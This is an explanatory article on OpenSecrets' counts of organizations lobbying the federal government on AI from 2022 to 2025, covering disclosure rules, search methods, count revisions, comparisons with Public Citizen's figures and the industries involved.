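# OpenSecrets' counts of organizations lobbying the US government on artificial intelligence, 2022 to 2025

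## How lobbying is disclosed and how OpenSecrets counts it

OpenSecrets, a nonprofit research group in Washington, D.C., that tracks money in US politics, counts the organizations that lobby the federal government on artificial intelligence (AI). When an organization pays for more than a small amount of federal lobbying, quarterly reports on that lobbying are filed with Congress. OpenSecrets searches those reports for mentions of AI. It found 158 organizations whose lobbying reports mentioned AI in 2022 and 774 in 2025. According to OpenSecrets' *2025 Annual Report*, 15,768 organizations reported federal lobbying of any kind that year, so roughly one in twenty mentioned AI.

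The 774 organizations were counted because of wording on a disclosure form. Some lobbied on AI bills all year, while others mentioned AI once in a long list of concerns. How much readers can conclude from the count therefore depends on the disclosure law, the forms and the search.

### The organization

OpenSecrets took its present form in 2021, when the Center for Responsive Politics merged with the National Institute on Money in Politics. Two retired senators, the Democrat Frank Church and the Republican Hugh Scott, had founded the Center in 1983. The Institute, in Helena, Montana, grew out of a project on money in western state politics. The merged group publishes data on campaign contributions, federal and state lobbying, spending by outside groups, and people who move between government and lobbying jobs. It also publishes its own news articles. By its own count, media outlets cited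 it about 19,500 times in 2025.

Foundations supplied $2.78 million of OpenSecrets' $4.4 million income that year, and individuals gave $826,000. The remaining $788,000 was earned and miscellaneous income. Its largest donors since 2020 include the Carnegie Corporation of New York, the Hewlett Foundation and the Open Society Foundations.

OpenSecrets' *2024 Annual Report* lists income of $3.09 million and expenses of $4.47 million, but the income figure excludes grants received earlier for use in 2024. In November 2024, OpenSecrets laid off a third of its staff, according to The Bulwark's December article *Open-Government Nonprofits Are Dying Off Just When They're Needed Most*. Common Dreams, citing Politico, put the number at ten people, including much of the research team. OpenSecrets hired seven people in 2025. Fourth-quarter lobbying reports reach Congress only in January, so OpenSecrets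 would have made any full-year count for 2024 after the layoffs.

### What the law makes organizations disclose

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires lobbying firms, and organizations with lobbyists on staff, to register with Congress and file quarterly reports. The clerk of the House and the secretary of the Senate collect the filings and explain the rules in *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025). The guidance is not legally binding, and the US Attorney for the District of Columbia enforces the act.

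Under the law, a client is a person or organization that pays someone to lobby on its behalf. A company that employs its own lobbyists is its own client. A lobbying firm is a business or self-employed person that lobbies for someone else. A lobbyist is an individual who is paid to lobby, makes more than one contact with a covered official for the client, and spends at least 20 percent of their working time for that client on lobbying over any three-month period. Time spent on a meeting, and on research and planning for it, counts toward the 20 percent. Covered officials include members of Congress and their staffs, the president, and the upper ranks of the executive branch. When a trade association hires lobbyists, the client is the association, not its members.

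A lobbying firm need not register for a client that pays it $3,500 or less for lobbying in a quarter, and an organization with its own lobbyists need not register if it spends $16,000 or less. These thresholds rose from $3,000 and $14,000 on January 1, 2025, according to Inside Political Law's *LDA's Registration Thresholds Increase for Lobbyist Employers and Lobbying Firms* (2025). The increase can only have lowered the 2025 count, and probably by very little. Registrants must keep reporting until they formally end their registration, even in a quarter when the money falls below the threshold.

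Lobbying reports are due 20 days after each quarter ends. A lobbying firm files a separate report for each client, while an organization with its own lobbyists files a single report on their work.

| Part of the lobbying report | What the filer enters |
|---|---|
| Client | The organization on whose behalf the lobbying took place |
| Income or expenses | One total for the quarter, covering all issues, to the nearest $10,000; below $5,000, only a tick in a box |
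| Issue code | A broad subject from a fixed list, such as taxes or health; filers may use several |
| Specific-issues field | Free text on the particular matters, with bill numbers where they apply |
| Bodies contacted | The houses of Congress and the federal agencies that the lobbyists approached |
| Lobbyists | The names of those who were active under each issue code |
| Foreign interest | Any stake that a foreign entity tied to the client has in the issues |

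A lobbying firm reports what it earned from the client, while an organization with its own lobbyists reports everything it spent on lobbying, including fees to outside firms and any part of its trade association dues that goes to lobbying. Neither divides the amount by subject, so a reader can learn a client's total lobbying spending but not the share that went to AI.

### From a word search to a count of clients

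Tariffs have their own issue code (TAR), which filers should use for every tariff bill under the guidance, so tariff lobbyists can largely be found by filtering on that code. AI lobbying has to be found another way. Mike Tanglis and Eileen O'Grady of the advocacy group Public Citizen went through five years of House filings for their report *Generative Influence* (2026). They explain that filers who lobbied on AI chose a broader issue code and wrote AI into the free text.

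The entries vary in how specific they are. One in the lobbying database of the news organization ProPublica reads "Issues related to mitigating catastrophic risks from advanced, general-purpose artificial intelligence." The same client also listed the AI Labeling Act of 2023 by name and number. In 2023, Apple listed the vaguer "Issues related to artificial intelligence and safety" and named no bill.

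OpenSecrets searches for the terms "AI" and "artificial intelligence," according to *AI Lobby Expands* (2024), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The search returns reports, and a single client can appear in a dozen of them in a year. Counting clients requires cleaning the data, because two filers may spell the same client's name differently and companies rename themselves after mergers. The Sunlight Foundation, a transparency group that used the same data, described this process in an older page, *Lobbying Methodology*. The Center for Responsive Politics took the filings from the Senate Office of Public Records, cleaned them and gave each organization one standard name. OpenSecrets still says it standardizes the raw records and removes duplicates.

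A subsidiary that employs its own lobbyists registers separately from its parent. Even with clean names, two counts of the same filings can differ just because one treats the subsidiary and its parent as one organization and the other treats them as two. Tanglis and O'Grady counted some subsidiaries under their parents, such as the software company Red Hat under IBM.

OpenSecrets' *Federal lobbying on artificial intelligence grows as legislative efforts stall*, from January 2024, reports 129 groups lobbying on AI in the first quarter of 2023, 235 in the second and 323 in the third. Those add up to 687, but the article's total for the nine months is just over 350 because OpenSecrets removes duplicates and most of the groups appeared in more than one quarter. An annual count is therefore higher than a typical quarter's, and one mention in one quarter puts a client on the list for the whole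 year.

### An invented example

The hospital group in this example is invented. It has lobbyists on staff and spends $400,000 on federal lobbying in one quarter, most of it on Medicare payment rates and drug prices. One line of its report, under the health code, mentions the use of AI in diagnosis. The search finds that line, and the hospital group adds one to the count of AI-lobbying organizations. If somebody then adds up the total lobbying spending of all AI-lobbying organizations, the whole $400,000 goes in, though the AI item may have taken up a single meeting. (News stories have sometimes presented sums of this kind as money spent on AI.)

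In the next quarter, the hospital group keeps its own lobbyists at the same cost and also hires two outside firms for $50,000 each. Both firms mention AI in their reports. Three lobbying reports now match the search instead of one, but the client count is still one because all three are for the same hospital group.

Spending totals are easier to get wrong. The group's own report must include the outside fees, so it now comes to $500,000, while each firm reports $50,000 of income. Adding the three reports gives $600,000, which counts the $100,000 in fees twice. Membership dues can also be counted twice. If the group belongs to a hospital association that also lobbies on AI, the association is a separate client, which raises the count by one, and the lobbying share of the group's dues is included in both organizations' totals.

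If the hospital group had no lobbyists of its own, it would file nothing. The two firms would name it as their client, and OpenSecrets would still count it once.

### What the search misses and what it overweights

Much AI lobbying is reported under other names. A report on "automated decision systems" or "machine learning" contains neither search term. Tanglis and O'Grady, who searched for several more terms than OpenSecrets, warn that any search for specific phrases will undercount, citing "energy infrastructure," which in some filings probably means data centers. OpenSecrets' search would also miss a report that listed only "S. 2691," the number of the AI Labeling Act. Some filers have listed only a bill's number, which is inadequate under the guidance because a bare number does not inform the public of the client's specific issue.

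Some people who lobby never have to file. The guidance gives the example of a law firm with two lawyers working for one client. The first meets officials but spends only 15 percent of her time for the client on lobbying. The second spends 25 percent of his time for the client on lobbying but never contacts an official. Neither is a lobbyist under the act, so the firm does not register for that client, whatever the client pays. By the same reasoning, a start-up can stay out of the records if its only lobbying is done by a chief executive who flies to Washington a few times a year to talk to senators about AI.

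State lobbying is missing too, since the federal act does not cover it. This is a large omission for AI because state legislatures were considering nearly 400 AI bills in 2024, according to a tally by the software lobbying group BSA cited in *AI Lobby Expands*. The act also leaves out grassroots campaigns, which urge the public to contact their representatives. But an organization may choose to report its expenses under tax-law definitions, which include both state lobbying and grassroots campaigns, so dollar totals are not always comparable between organizations.

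These gaps make the count too low. The search can also make it too high, because "AI" has other meanings. Health policy documents, for example, use "AI/AN" for American Indians and Alaska Natives, and a raw text search would include those matches unless someone checked them.

A bigger difficulty is that each matching organization adds one to the count, however much of its lobbying concerns AI. The American Medical Association spent $21.2 million on lobbying in 2023, but according to *AI Lobby Expands*, AI was probably a small part of that because medicine raises so many policy questions. The AI developer Anthropic spent $210,000 in the first nine months of that year, and the lobbying OpenSecrets describes was for a national AI research infrastructure and more money for the federal standards agency. The forms also don't show what position an organization took, so the count doesn't distinguish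 clients that want strict rules for AI from those that want none.

Reading the records more closely can recover some of this information. For a 2009 study of climate lobbying, the Center for Public Integrity, an investigative newsroom, went through each record and marked whether the client had hired the lobbyist for climate policy alone or for several issues. This method is labor-intensive, and it still cannot show how much of a mixed engagement went to any one subject, because the filers did not report that.

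Changes in vocabulary also weaken a word search run over several years. Tanglis and O'Grady note that AI was present in earlier lobbying on matters such as autonomous vehicles, "just not named." A carmaker that wrote "automated driving" in 2021 and "AI in vehicles" in 2024 would join the count in 2024, even if it was asking Congress for the same thing in both years.

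## The number of organizations, year by year

Nearly half of the rise in OpenSecrets' count between 2022 and 2025 came in 2023. The totals came out at different times, mostly through news outlets, so several numbers circulate for the same year.

OpenSecrets made its first full-year count for 2023 for the broadcaster CNBC. Tech Newsday's *Lobbying hits new records amidst discussions about AI* (2024) reported that count as over 450 organizations, up 185% from 158 in 2022. TIME magazine (2024) gave the exact number as 451. ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*, an Associated Press (AP) story from before the November 2024 election, gave 460 for 2023 and 462 for 2024. TechCrunch's *AI companies upped their federal lobbying spend in 2024 amid regulatory uncertainty* (2025) reported 458 for 2023 and 648 for 2024.

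| Period | Organizations | Published | Where the figure appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 158 | February 2024 | Tech Newsday, from the count for CNBC |
| First quarter of 2023 | 129 | January 2024 | OpenSecrets |
| Second quarter of 2023 | 235 | January 2024 | OpenSecrets |
| Third quarter of 2023 | 323 | January 2024 | OpenSecrets |
| 2023 | 451 | Spring 2024 | TIME |
| 2023, revised | 460 | 2024 | ABC News (AP story); *AI Lobby Expands* |
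| 2023, revised again | 458 | January 2025 | TechCrunch |
| Part of 2024, probably the first quarter | 462 | 2024 | ABC News (AP story) |
| First half of 2024 | 556 | 2024 | OpenSecrets data, given as "more than 550" in *AI Lobby Expands* |
| 2024 | 648 | January 2025 | TechCrunch |
| 2025 | 774 | 2026 | OpenSecrets |

In 2025, 774 organizations appeared in more than 3,500 lobbying reports that mentioned AI, an average of about four and a half reports each. Large companies that hire many firms raise this average, so many organizations may have mentioned AI only once rather than in every quarter.

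### Revisions and part-year figures

OpenSecrets' count for 2023 rose from 451 to 460 and then fell to 458. Late paperwork can change a lobbying total in this way. For example, Issue One's *Lobbying disclosures reveal Big Tech spends more than $226,000 per day* (2026) was updated on July 21, 2026, one day after the quarterly deadline, to include a report from TikTok's US business that had not been on the Senate's website when Issue One first added up the spending. The report raised the total by $740,000.

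The causes of OpenSecrets' own revisions can only be inferred. CNBC published its story on February 2, 2024, less than two weeks after the fourth-quarter reports were due, so some reports had probably not arrived. Late reports would explain the rise to 460, but they are a poor explanation for the drop to 458 because a late report cannot remove a client. An amended report could remove one if the filer deleted the AI item. OpenSecrets may also have found that two names on its list belonged to the same organization.

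The revisions are at most 2% and hardly affect the trend. But the 648 for 2024 was an even earlier count, which TechCrunch published on January 24, 2025, within days of the deadline. If late reports added nine organizations, as they may have for 2023, growth in 2025 would be 18% instead of 19%.

AP's figure of 462 organizations for 2024 probably covers only the first quarter, although AP reported that the number "grew slightly" from 460, as if the two figures covered equal periods. The figure cannot cover all of 2024, because AP's story came out before the election and the full-year count reached 648. It cannot cover the first half either, because OpenSecrets counted 556 for that period. The date of OpenSecrets' second article on AI lobbying also fits the first quarter. Tanglis and O'Grady give it as June 27, 2024, when first-quarter reports were in and second-quarter reports were not due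 for another three weeks. AP did not identify the study it used, so this explanation is not certain.

If this reading is right, the growth described as slight was large, because more organizations mentioned AI in the first three months of 2024 than in all of 2023, and the first-quarter count rose from 129 to 462 in a year. *AI Lobby Expands* has a milder form of the same problem, since its growth of "more than 20 percent" compares six months of 2024 with all twelve months of 2023.

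### How fast the count grew

With 458 as the total for 2023, the count grew by 300 organizations (190%) in 2023, 190 (41%) in 2024 and 126 (19%) in 2025. With 451 or 460 instead, growth was 185% or 191% in 2023 and 44% or 41% in 2024. Fewer organizations were added each year, so the percentages fell not only because the base was larger. The count rose by 390% from 2022 to 2025.

The yearly totals don't show how many organizations joined or left the list. According to TIME, 334 of the 451 organizations in the 2023 count were lobbying on AI for the first time. Only 117 were not new, so at least 41 of the 158 organizations counted in 2022, about a quarter, did not return in 2023. Some may have stopped lobbying altogether, while others may have kept lobbying without writing "AI" on the form.

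The number of organizations grew very little between 2020 and 2022. OpenSecrets reported that the 774 organizations in 2025 were a 423% increase over 2020. Dividing 774 by 5.23 gives a 2020 base of about 148, so the count rose by only about ten by 2022. This assumes that 423% is the increase and not the ratio of the two counts, a confusion found in some reports on these data. If it were the ratio, the base would be 183 and the count would have fallen by 2022.

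According to PYMNTS's *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC* (2025), the Financial Times found more than 500 organizations lobbying on AI in the first half of 2025, about the same as in the first half of 2024. OpenSecrets' count for the whole of 2025, however, rose 19%. In 2024, 92 organizations joined OpenSecrets' count after June. If its count for the first half of 2025 was level with a year earlier, at around 556, more than 200 must have joined after June 2025.

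That is possible, because the dispute over whether federal policy should override state AI laws continued through the second half of the year and ended with an executive order from President Trump in December. It is at least as likely that the Financial Times, which used reports released that same week, missed late filers or searched for different words.

A full-year count for 2026 will not be available until the fourth-quarter reports are filed in January 2027. The closest available measure comes from Bloomberg Government, a news and data service. Oprysko (2026), in *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech*, reports that more than 100 newcomers hired lobbyists for the first time in the first quarter of 2026, as AI policy fights intensified. Lobbying firms' revenue from AI-related work was 36% higher than a year earlier. OpenSecrets' count rose by 126 in all of 2025, but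 that figure subtracts departures and Oprysko's does not, so the newcomers do not prove that growth has sped up again. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, from October 2026, found that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent 61% more on lobbying in the third quarter than a year before, but all three were already lobbying, so this does not show how many other organizations joined them.

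### Public Citizen's counts

Public Citizen has counted AI lobbying twice, both times with a wider search than OpenSecrets'. *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC*, published in May 2024, covers 2019 to 2023 and includes autonomous vehicles, facial recognition and closely related subjects. Tanglis and O'Grady's 2026 report covers 2020 to 2025 and adds data centers.

| Count | Search | Start | End | Increase |
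|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSecrets, 2022 to 2023 | "AI" and "artificial intelligence" | 158 | 451 | 293 (185%) |
| Public Citizen, 2022 to 2023 | Also autonomous vehicles, facial recognition and related terms | 272 | 566 | 294 (108%) |
| OpenSecrets, 2022 to 2025 | "AI" and "artificial intelligence" | 158 | 774 | 616 (390%) |
| Tanglis and O'Grady, 2022 to 2025 | Also autonomous vehicles, data centers and a few other terms | Just over 300 | More than 1,000 | About 700 (more than tripled) |

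For 2023 the two groups found almost exactly the same number of additional organizations, 293 and 294, yet one growth rate is 185% and the other 108%. The wider search simply starts from a higher base. It picked up 114 more clients than OpenSecrets in 2022 and 115 more in 2023. Many of these were presumably lobbying on self-driving cars or facial recognition before most of Washington took an interest in AI. When the same number of newcomers joins a larger group, the percentage is smaller. (That the figures agree to within one organization is partly luck, because the two groups also clean client names differently.)

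A growth rate for AI lobbying means little without the search terms used to calculate it. The number of organizations added is more reliable, at least for 2023.

Tanglis and O'Grady warn that adding data centers raised their figures for earlier years. The number of clients in 2022 went from 272 in the first report to just over 300 in the second, and the number of individual lobbyists in 2023 went from 2,136 to 2,210. Comparing the old 272 with the new 1,000 would give growth of about 270%, part of which would come from the change of method.

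The new term, data centers, also matters more each year. Tanglis and O'Grady found 68 lobbyists who mentioned data centers in 2022, and Sludge's *AI Boom on K Street* (2026) gives their figures as 78 for 2023 and 406 for 2025. (Tanglis and O'Grady's report puts the growth since 2022 at 449% in one passage and at nearly 500% in another. The increase from 68 to 406 is 497%.) The difference between searches that include data centers and those that do not will therefore grow, and the gap between Public Citizen's and OpenSecrets' counts did widen, from roughly 150 clients in 2022 to more than 225 in 2025.

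Data centers are unlikely to account for the whole gap. In Tanglis and O'Grady's 2025 count, 90% of the lobbyists were included because a report mentioned AI by name. If the same were true of clients, OpenSecrets' narrower search would have found about 900 of the 1,000 in their count, but it found 774. The share among clients may well be lower, since a lobbyist with five clients falls within the 90% if a report for just one of them mentions AI. Differences in data cleaning could also contribute to the gap, although Public Citizen counts some subsidiaries as part of their parent companies, which should make its count smaller.

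Tanglis and O'Grady also counted individual lobbyists and lobbyist-client relationships. A relationship is one lobbyist working for one client, so a lobbyist with five clients counts five times. They added this third measure because the number of clients doesn't change when a company goes from two AI lobbyists to twenty, and the number of lobbyists doesn't change when one of them goes from five AI clients to ten.

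| Measure | 2022 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clients | Just over 300 | More than 1,000 | More than tripled |
| Individual lobbyists | 1,332 | 3,570 | 168% |
| Lobbyist-client relationships | 1,672 | 6,110 | 265% |

The average AI lobbyist had about 1.3 AI clients in 2022 and 1.7 in 2025 (the third row divided by the second). The number of AI lobbyists per client barely changed, from between five and six in 2022 to about six in 2025. Relationships grew so much mainly because there were more clients, and the clients increasingly shared the same lobbyists. The report sometimes describes the 6,110 relationships as the number of lobbyists that clients hired, but only 3,570 people were involved.

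The number of individual lobbyists working on AI followed the same pattern as OpenSecrets' count of organizations. It was 1,311 in 2020, 1,269 in 2021 and 1,332 in 2022, then rose 66% to 2,210 in 2023, 40% to 3,101 in 2024 and another 15% in 2025. The total number of federal lobbyists grew by only 8% between 2022 and 2025, to 13,699, while the share working at least partly on AI rose from 11% to 26%. Most of the increase must therefore have come from people who would have been lobbying anyway and had added AI to their subjects.

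### Why the number rose

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 best fits the timing of the increase. Both groups' counts are flat until 2022 and rise sharply in 2023. OpenSecrets found 129 organizations in the first quarter of 2023, not far short of the total for all of 2022. The fastest quarterly growth, 82%, came in the spring, just after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts* (2025), Paul Stimers, a lobbyist at the law firm Holland & Knight, credits ChatGPT and other large language models with putting the industry's issues at the forefront. Joel Richard of the lobbying firm Invariant told Bloomberg Government in March 2026 that "the ChatGPT moment was real for a lot of folks."

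A chatbot's popularity would give a hospital or university reason to lobby only if the institution also expected something from the government. TIME attributed the growth in lobbying to the increasing number of AI bills in Congress. The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, counted at least 48 bills in 2023 that would regulate AI, and by the following year the total since the start of 2023 had passed 115.

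Some organizations lobbied on specific bills. Harvard, Princeton and Stanford lobbied on the CREATE AI Act, which would set up a national AI research infrastructure. The American Federation of Teachers and the union for stage employees lobbied on the AI Labeling Act, which would require labels on AI-generated media.

Bills cannot fully explain the increase. None of the 48 had come to a vote in either chamber by January 2024, yet the number of organizations kept rising. The American Action Forum, a policy institute, lists at least 99 AI-related bills in the Congress that began in 2025, according to POGO. The two institutes use different definitions, but their lists do not show that the pace of new bills rose along with the number of organizations. Oprysko also found that many of the 2026 newcomers were not necessarily trying to advance specific legislation. Some wanted to sell AI tools to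 federal agencies, and others were paying to find out what was coming.

OpenSecrets' quarterly count rose by 150% between the first and third quarters of 2023, before President Biden signed his executive order on AI on October 30. The order therefore didn't start the rise, though Public Citizen's 2024 report attributes much of the growth in AI lobbying to it because it assigned tasks to many federal agencies. The report's evidence is that the number of lobbyists approaching the White House on AI-related issues went from 323 in the first quarter of 2023 to 931 in the fourth.

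President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI may have increased the number of organizations lobbying on the subject. OpenSecrets had counted just over 350 in the first nine months of 2023, so about 100 of the year's 451 appeared only in the last three months. That is more than joined in the second half of 2024. The continued growth in 2025 must have had other causes, since Trump revoked the order that January.

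Part of the rise may come from organizations relabeling work they already did. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the tech lobbying group Chamber of Progress, told Bloomberg Government that people who had done tech policy lobbying had "probably rebranded" themselves as AI lobbyists. Public Citizen already counted organizations that wrote "facial recognition" or "autonomous vehicles." If those organizations had merely switched to "AI," OpenSecrets' count would have risen while Public Citizen's stayed the same, and the gap between the two would have shrunk in 2023. Instead, it went from 114 to 115, so relabeling cannot have been a large part of the first year's rise unless new organizations lobbying on the older subjects replaced those that switched.

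This comparison does not cover earlier lobbying on data analytics or software that was described in other terms. Bloomberg Government searched for many of those terms in its ranking of lobbying firms, including "big data," "internet of things," "machine learning" and "robotics." But the ranking covers only the first three quarters of 2025 and measures revenue, not the number of clients. Searching lobbying reports from 2020 onward for the same terms would show how many of the organizations that now lobby on AI were already lobbying on similar issues.

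## Which sectors drove the rise

Most of the organizations that joined the count came from outside the technology industry, but technology companies lobbied on the most AI bills. OpenSecrets reported in January 2024 that Microsoft had lobbied on at least 12 in the first nine months of 2023, Google on four, and Meta and Amazon on three each. Apple named no AI bill.

### The bills

OpenSecrets named some of the clients that lobbied on four of the bills.

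| Bill | What it would do | Clients that lobbied on it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Labeling Act | Require a clear and lasting disclosure on AI-generated media | Google, Microsoft, Meta, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the American Federation of Teachers, the stage employees' union |
| Algorithmic Accountability Act | Have the Federal Trade Commission require impact assessments of algorithms that make decisions in areas such as housing, credit and education | Microsoft, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) |
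| CREATE AI Act | Set up a national AI research infrastructure with public tools and datasets | Anthropic, Harvard, Princeton, Stanford |
| National AI Commission Act | Create a 20-person commission to advise the government on AI | Microsoft, Google |

Clients in the same row may have wanted different things. The teachers' union, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Writers Guild of America supported the AI Labeling Act, according to Axios' *Schatz, Kennedy roll out AI labeling bill* (2023). Google, Microsoft and Meta took no public position on it. All three had their own labeling projects: Google promised to mark the output of its image generator, Meta told political advertisers to disclose their use of AI, and Microsoft had helped found a group that develops cryptographic records of where content came from. A company with its own system might support or oppose a labeling law depending on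 whether the law matched that system.

The *AI Labeling Act of 2023*, which put the labeling duty on "each generative artificial intelligence system," did not pass. Its sponsors' new version, the *AI Labeling Act of 2026*, puts that duty on the system's provider. The Authors Guild endorsed the new version, according to Senator Curtis's office (*Bill would require clear labels on AI-made content*).

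A Senate committee approved the CREATE AI Act in July 2024 (LegiScan, *CREATE AI Act of 2023*, 2023), and a House committee approved the companion bill by voice vote that September (LegiScan, *US SB2714*, 2024). The act reached the Senate calendar on December 17 (FastDemocracy, *CREATE AI Act of 2024*, 2023), but that Congress ended about two weeks later without a floor vote.

### Clients by industry in 2023

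OpenSecrets names clients in its coverage but doesn't break down the total by industry. Public Citizen assigned each of the 566 clients in its own, wider count for 2023 to one industry. The shares and averages in this table come from Public Citizen's figures.

| Industry | Clients | Share of clients | Lobbyist-client relationships | Average per client |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 99 | 17% | 699 | 7.1 |
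| Advocacy | 63 | 11% | 425 | 6.7 |
| Financial services | 53 | 9% | 383 | 7.2 |
| Education | 53 | 9% | 156 | 2.9 |
| Transportation | 52 | 9% | 285 | 5.5 |
| Media | 43 | 8% | 235 | 5.5 |
| Defense and security | 30 | 5% | 168 | 5.6 |
| Healthcare | 28 | 5% | 179 | 6.4 |
| Manufacturing | 28 | 5% | 237 | 8.5 |
| Services and retail | 23 | 4% | 125 | 5.4 |
| Pharmaceuticals | 23 | 4% | 139 | 6.0 |
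| Consulting | 21 | 4% | 87 | 4.1 |
| Telecommunications | 15 | 3% | 140 | 9.3 |
| Labor unions | 12 | 2% | 79 | 6.6 |
| Research | 9 | 2% | 23 | 2.6 |
| Utilities and natural resources | 8 | 1% | 33 | 4.1 |
| Government | 6 | 1% | 17 | 2.8 |
| All | 566 | 100% | 3,410 | 6.0 |

The text of Public Citizen's report gives technology's share of clients as 16%, but 99 out of 566 is 17%. The text also lists 54 financial clients instead of 53 and ranks transportation sixth instead of fifth. Public Citizen may have written the text from a slightly earlier version of the data. These differences don't affect the overall picture.

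Public Citizen did not publish the same breakdown for 2022, but technology clients could account for at most about a third of the rise in 2023. Even if all 99 of them had been new, the other 195 of the 294 clients added that year would have come from other industries.

The real share from other industries was probably higher, because many technology companies were lobbying on AI before the surge. In *Companies leaping into AI lobbying fray*, a Politico Pro analysis, Izaguirre (2023) sorted by industry the 138 organizations that mentioned AI in the first quarter of 2023. Technology accounted for 67, or 49%, universities and health care for 12 each, financial services for ten and defense for four. Only a little over 30 organizations across all industries had started lobbying on AI in the previous two quarters.

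Differences in method could explain part of the fall in the technology industry's share from 49% in one quarter to 17% for the year. Public Citizen's wider search terms explain little of it, because even if the 115 extra clients they found were all outside technology, the industry's share of OpenSecrets' 451 would be only about 22%. Politico may have used a broader definition of technology, which would explain more.

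Many of the organizations that started lobbying on AI were already lobbying on other issues. Visa, the drug maker GSK and the accounting firm Ernst & Young began to mention AI in their lobbying reports in 2023, according to TIME. Two congressional staffers told the magazine that they were meeting about as many lobbyists as before, but AI came up much more often.

### What businesses wanted

Technology companies publicly supported some regulation. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called for a federal licensing system and a new agency for powerful AI. In private meetings, however, companies tended to push for permissive or voluntary rules, according to people TIME interviewed. Divyansh Kaushik of the advisory firm Beacon Global Strategies said that most companies were trying to strengthen national security or economic competitiveness, but that profit also mattered to them.

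The chipmaker Nvidia hired its first lobbyist in late 2022, and its lobbyists criticized a think tank's proposal to build governance mechanisms into AI chips, according to Politico reporting cited in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #35*. The center's sister organization lobbies for measures against large-scale AI risks, so the center has a stake in this dispute. By 2025, whether federal policy should override state AI rules had become a dominant lobbying subject, according to Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Hill Watch Live* (2026).

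AI developers have also moved into other industries. Anthropic introduced a health care product in January 2026 and had recently hired Avenue Solutions, a lobbying firm with mostly health care clients, according to Axios' *How AI swallowed tech lobbying in 2025*.

Banks, card companies and insurers had reasons to follow AI. JPMorgan Chase, Morgan Stanley, Citi and Visa announced plans for generative AI in 2023, and the Algorithmic Accountability Act would have covered automated credit decisions. According to Public Citizen, the American Property Casualty Insurance Association had 30 lobbyists on AI-related issues in 2023, as many as General Motors.

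Venture capital firms, which Tanglis and O'Grady count under financial services, lobby as investors in AI companies. Ben Horowitz of Andreessen Horowitz wrote in December 2023 that the firm would back candidates who opposed rules that would stifle innovation. General Catalyst and Sequoia Capital registered lobbyists for the first time in 2024, according to Truthdig's *Coders Want In on the Kill Chain*. Andreessen Horowitz was already in Izaguirre's data for early 2023, although Truthdig describes venture capitalists as only starting to hire lobbyists in 2024.

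Health care and pharmaceuticals together had 51 clients in 2023, almost as many as finance. Hospitals buy AI tools and drug companies use AI in research, so federal health rules can affect both even if Congress passes no AI law. In October 2023, President Biden ordered the Department of Health and Human Services to set up an AI task force, and the department also issued rules on AI tools in health care that took effect in 2024. Public Citizen counted 364 lobbyists who approached the department that year and worked on AI-related issues, more than for any other executive agency except the White House and the Commerce Department.

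Transportation lobbying was mainly about self-driving vehicles. Industry-backed groups wanted wider exemptions from existing rules so that companies could put more of these vehicles on the road.

### Universities, unions and advocacy groups

Harvard, Princeton and Stanford wanted public computing resources for research. OpenSecrets reported that Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI argued the CREATE AI Act would counterbalance the concentration of computing resources in large technology companies. MIT and Yale also reported lobbying on AI in 2023. Education had as many clients as finance that year but less than half as many lobbyist-client relationships, because a typical university had only about three lobbyists on AI.

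Unions were concerned with AI's effects on work and with AI-generated media that imitates human work. Public Citizen counted 12 labor organizations lobbying on AI in 2023, including the AFL-CIO, the largest US union federation, which did so for the first time that year.

Civil rights groups focused on discrimination by automated systems. The ACLU lobbied on six AI bills in the first nine months of 2023, half as many as Microsoft. The ACLU had called for laws requiring audits of these systems but had not commented publicly on the Algorithmic Accountability Act. AARP, which represents older Americans, and the National Fair Housing Alliance also lobbied on AI and discrimination.

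A handful of the clients in the count were groups set up to address risks from advanced AI, which was their sole reason for lobbying. In October 2023, Semafor's *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* reported that the Center for AI Safety had recently registered its first federal lobbyist. The Center for AI Policy registered to support legislation against catastrophic risks and also lobbied on the AI Labeling Act, according to ProPublica's *Lobbying by Center for AI Policy, Inc*. Its executive director, Green-Lowe, later wrote that it would have to close unless it raised more money within 30 days.

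### Defense contractors

OpenSecrets focused on defense contractors in its 2026 article on AI lobbying. Public Citizen counted 30 defense and security clients in 2023, and Tanglis and O'Grady counted 57 in 2025. Anduril, which makes drones and other autonomous weapons, had 35 lobbyists working on AI in 2025. The data company Palantir had 16, and the older contractor L3Harris had six.

Many of the newer companies' demands concern how the Pentagon buys technology. According to *The rise of the military-technology complex* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026), Palantir and others have pressed for more use of "other transaction" agreements, which are exempt from standard contracting rules. A company that completes a successful prototype under one can go straight to production without competing again. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, told a Senate subcommittee in 2023 that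 the Pentagon should be more comfortable with these agreements. In 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made them a preferred way to buy software. Frank Kendall, who once ran Pentagon purchasing, warned that they also make sweetheart deals easier.

The Bulletin found that nine AI companies raised their spending on defense lobbying from about $650,000 to $7.7 million over a decade. These figures include defense lobbying unrelated to AI and do not show how much of the increase came after 2022.

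A client that lists the annual defense bill in a lobbying report may not be a defense contractor. The bill is one of the few that Congress reliably passes, so lobbyists from many industries try to attach unrelated measures to it. Bloomberg Government's *Year-End Defense Bill Lures Lobbyists Looking to Hitch a Ride* (2025) reports that AI policy was a particular focus of these efforts in late 2025.

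### How the mix looked in 2025

Tanglis and O'Grady's 2025 categories resemble those in Public Citizen's earlier report, but they cover different companies.

| Category | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | 99 clients | 200 clients in software and services, without Meta or Google |
| Finance | 53 clients | 58 clients in financial services |
| Media | 43 clients | 54 clients, with Meta and Google |
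| Defense | 30 clients | 57 clients, drawn from several industries |
| Business share of lobbyist-client relationships | 85% | 82% |

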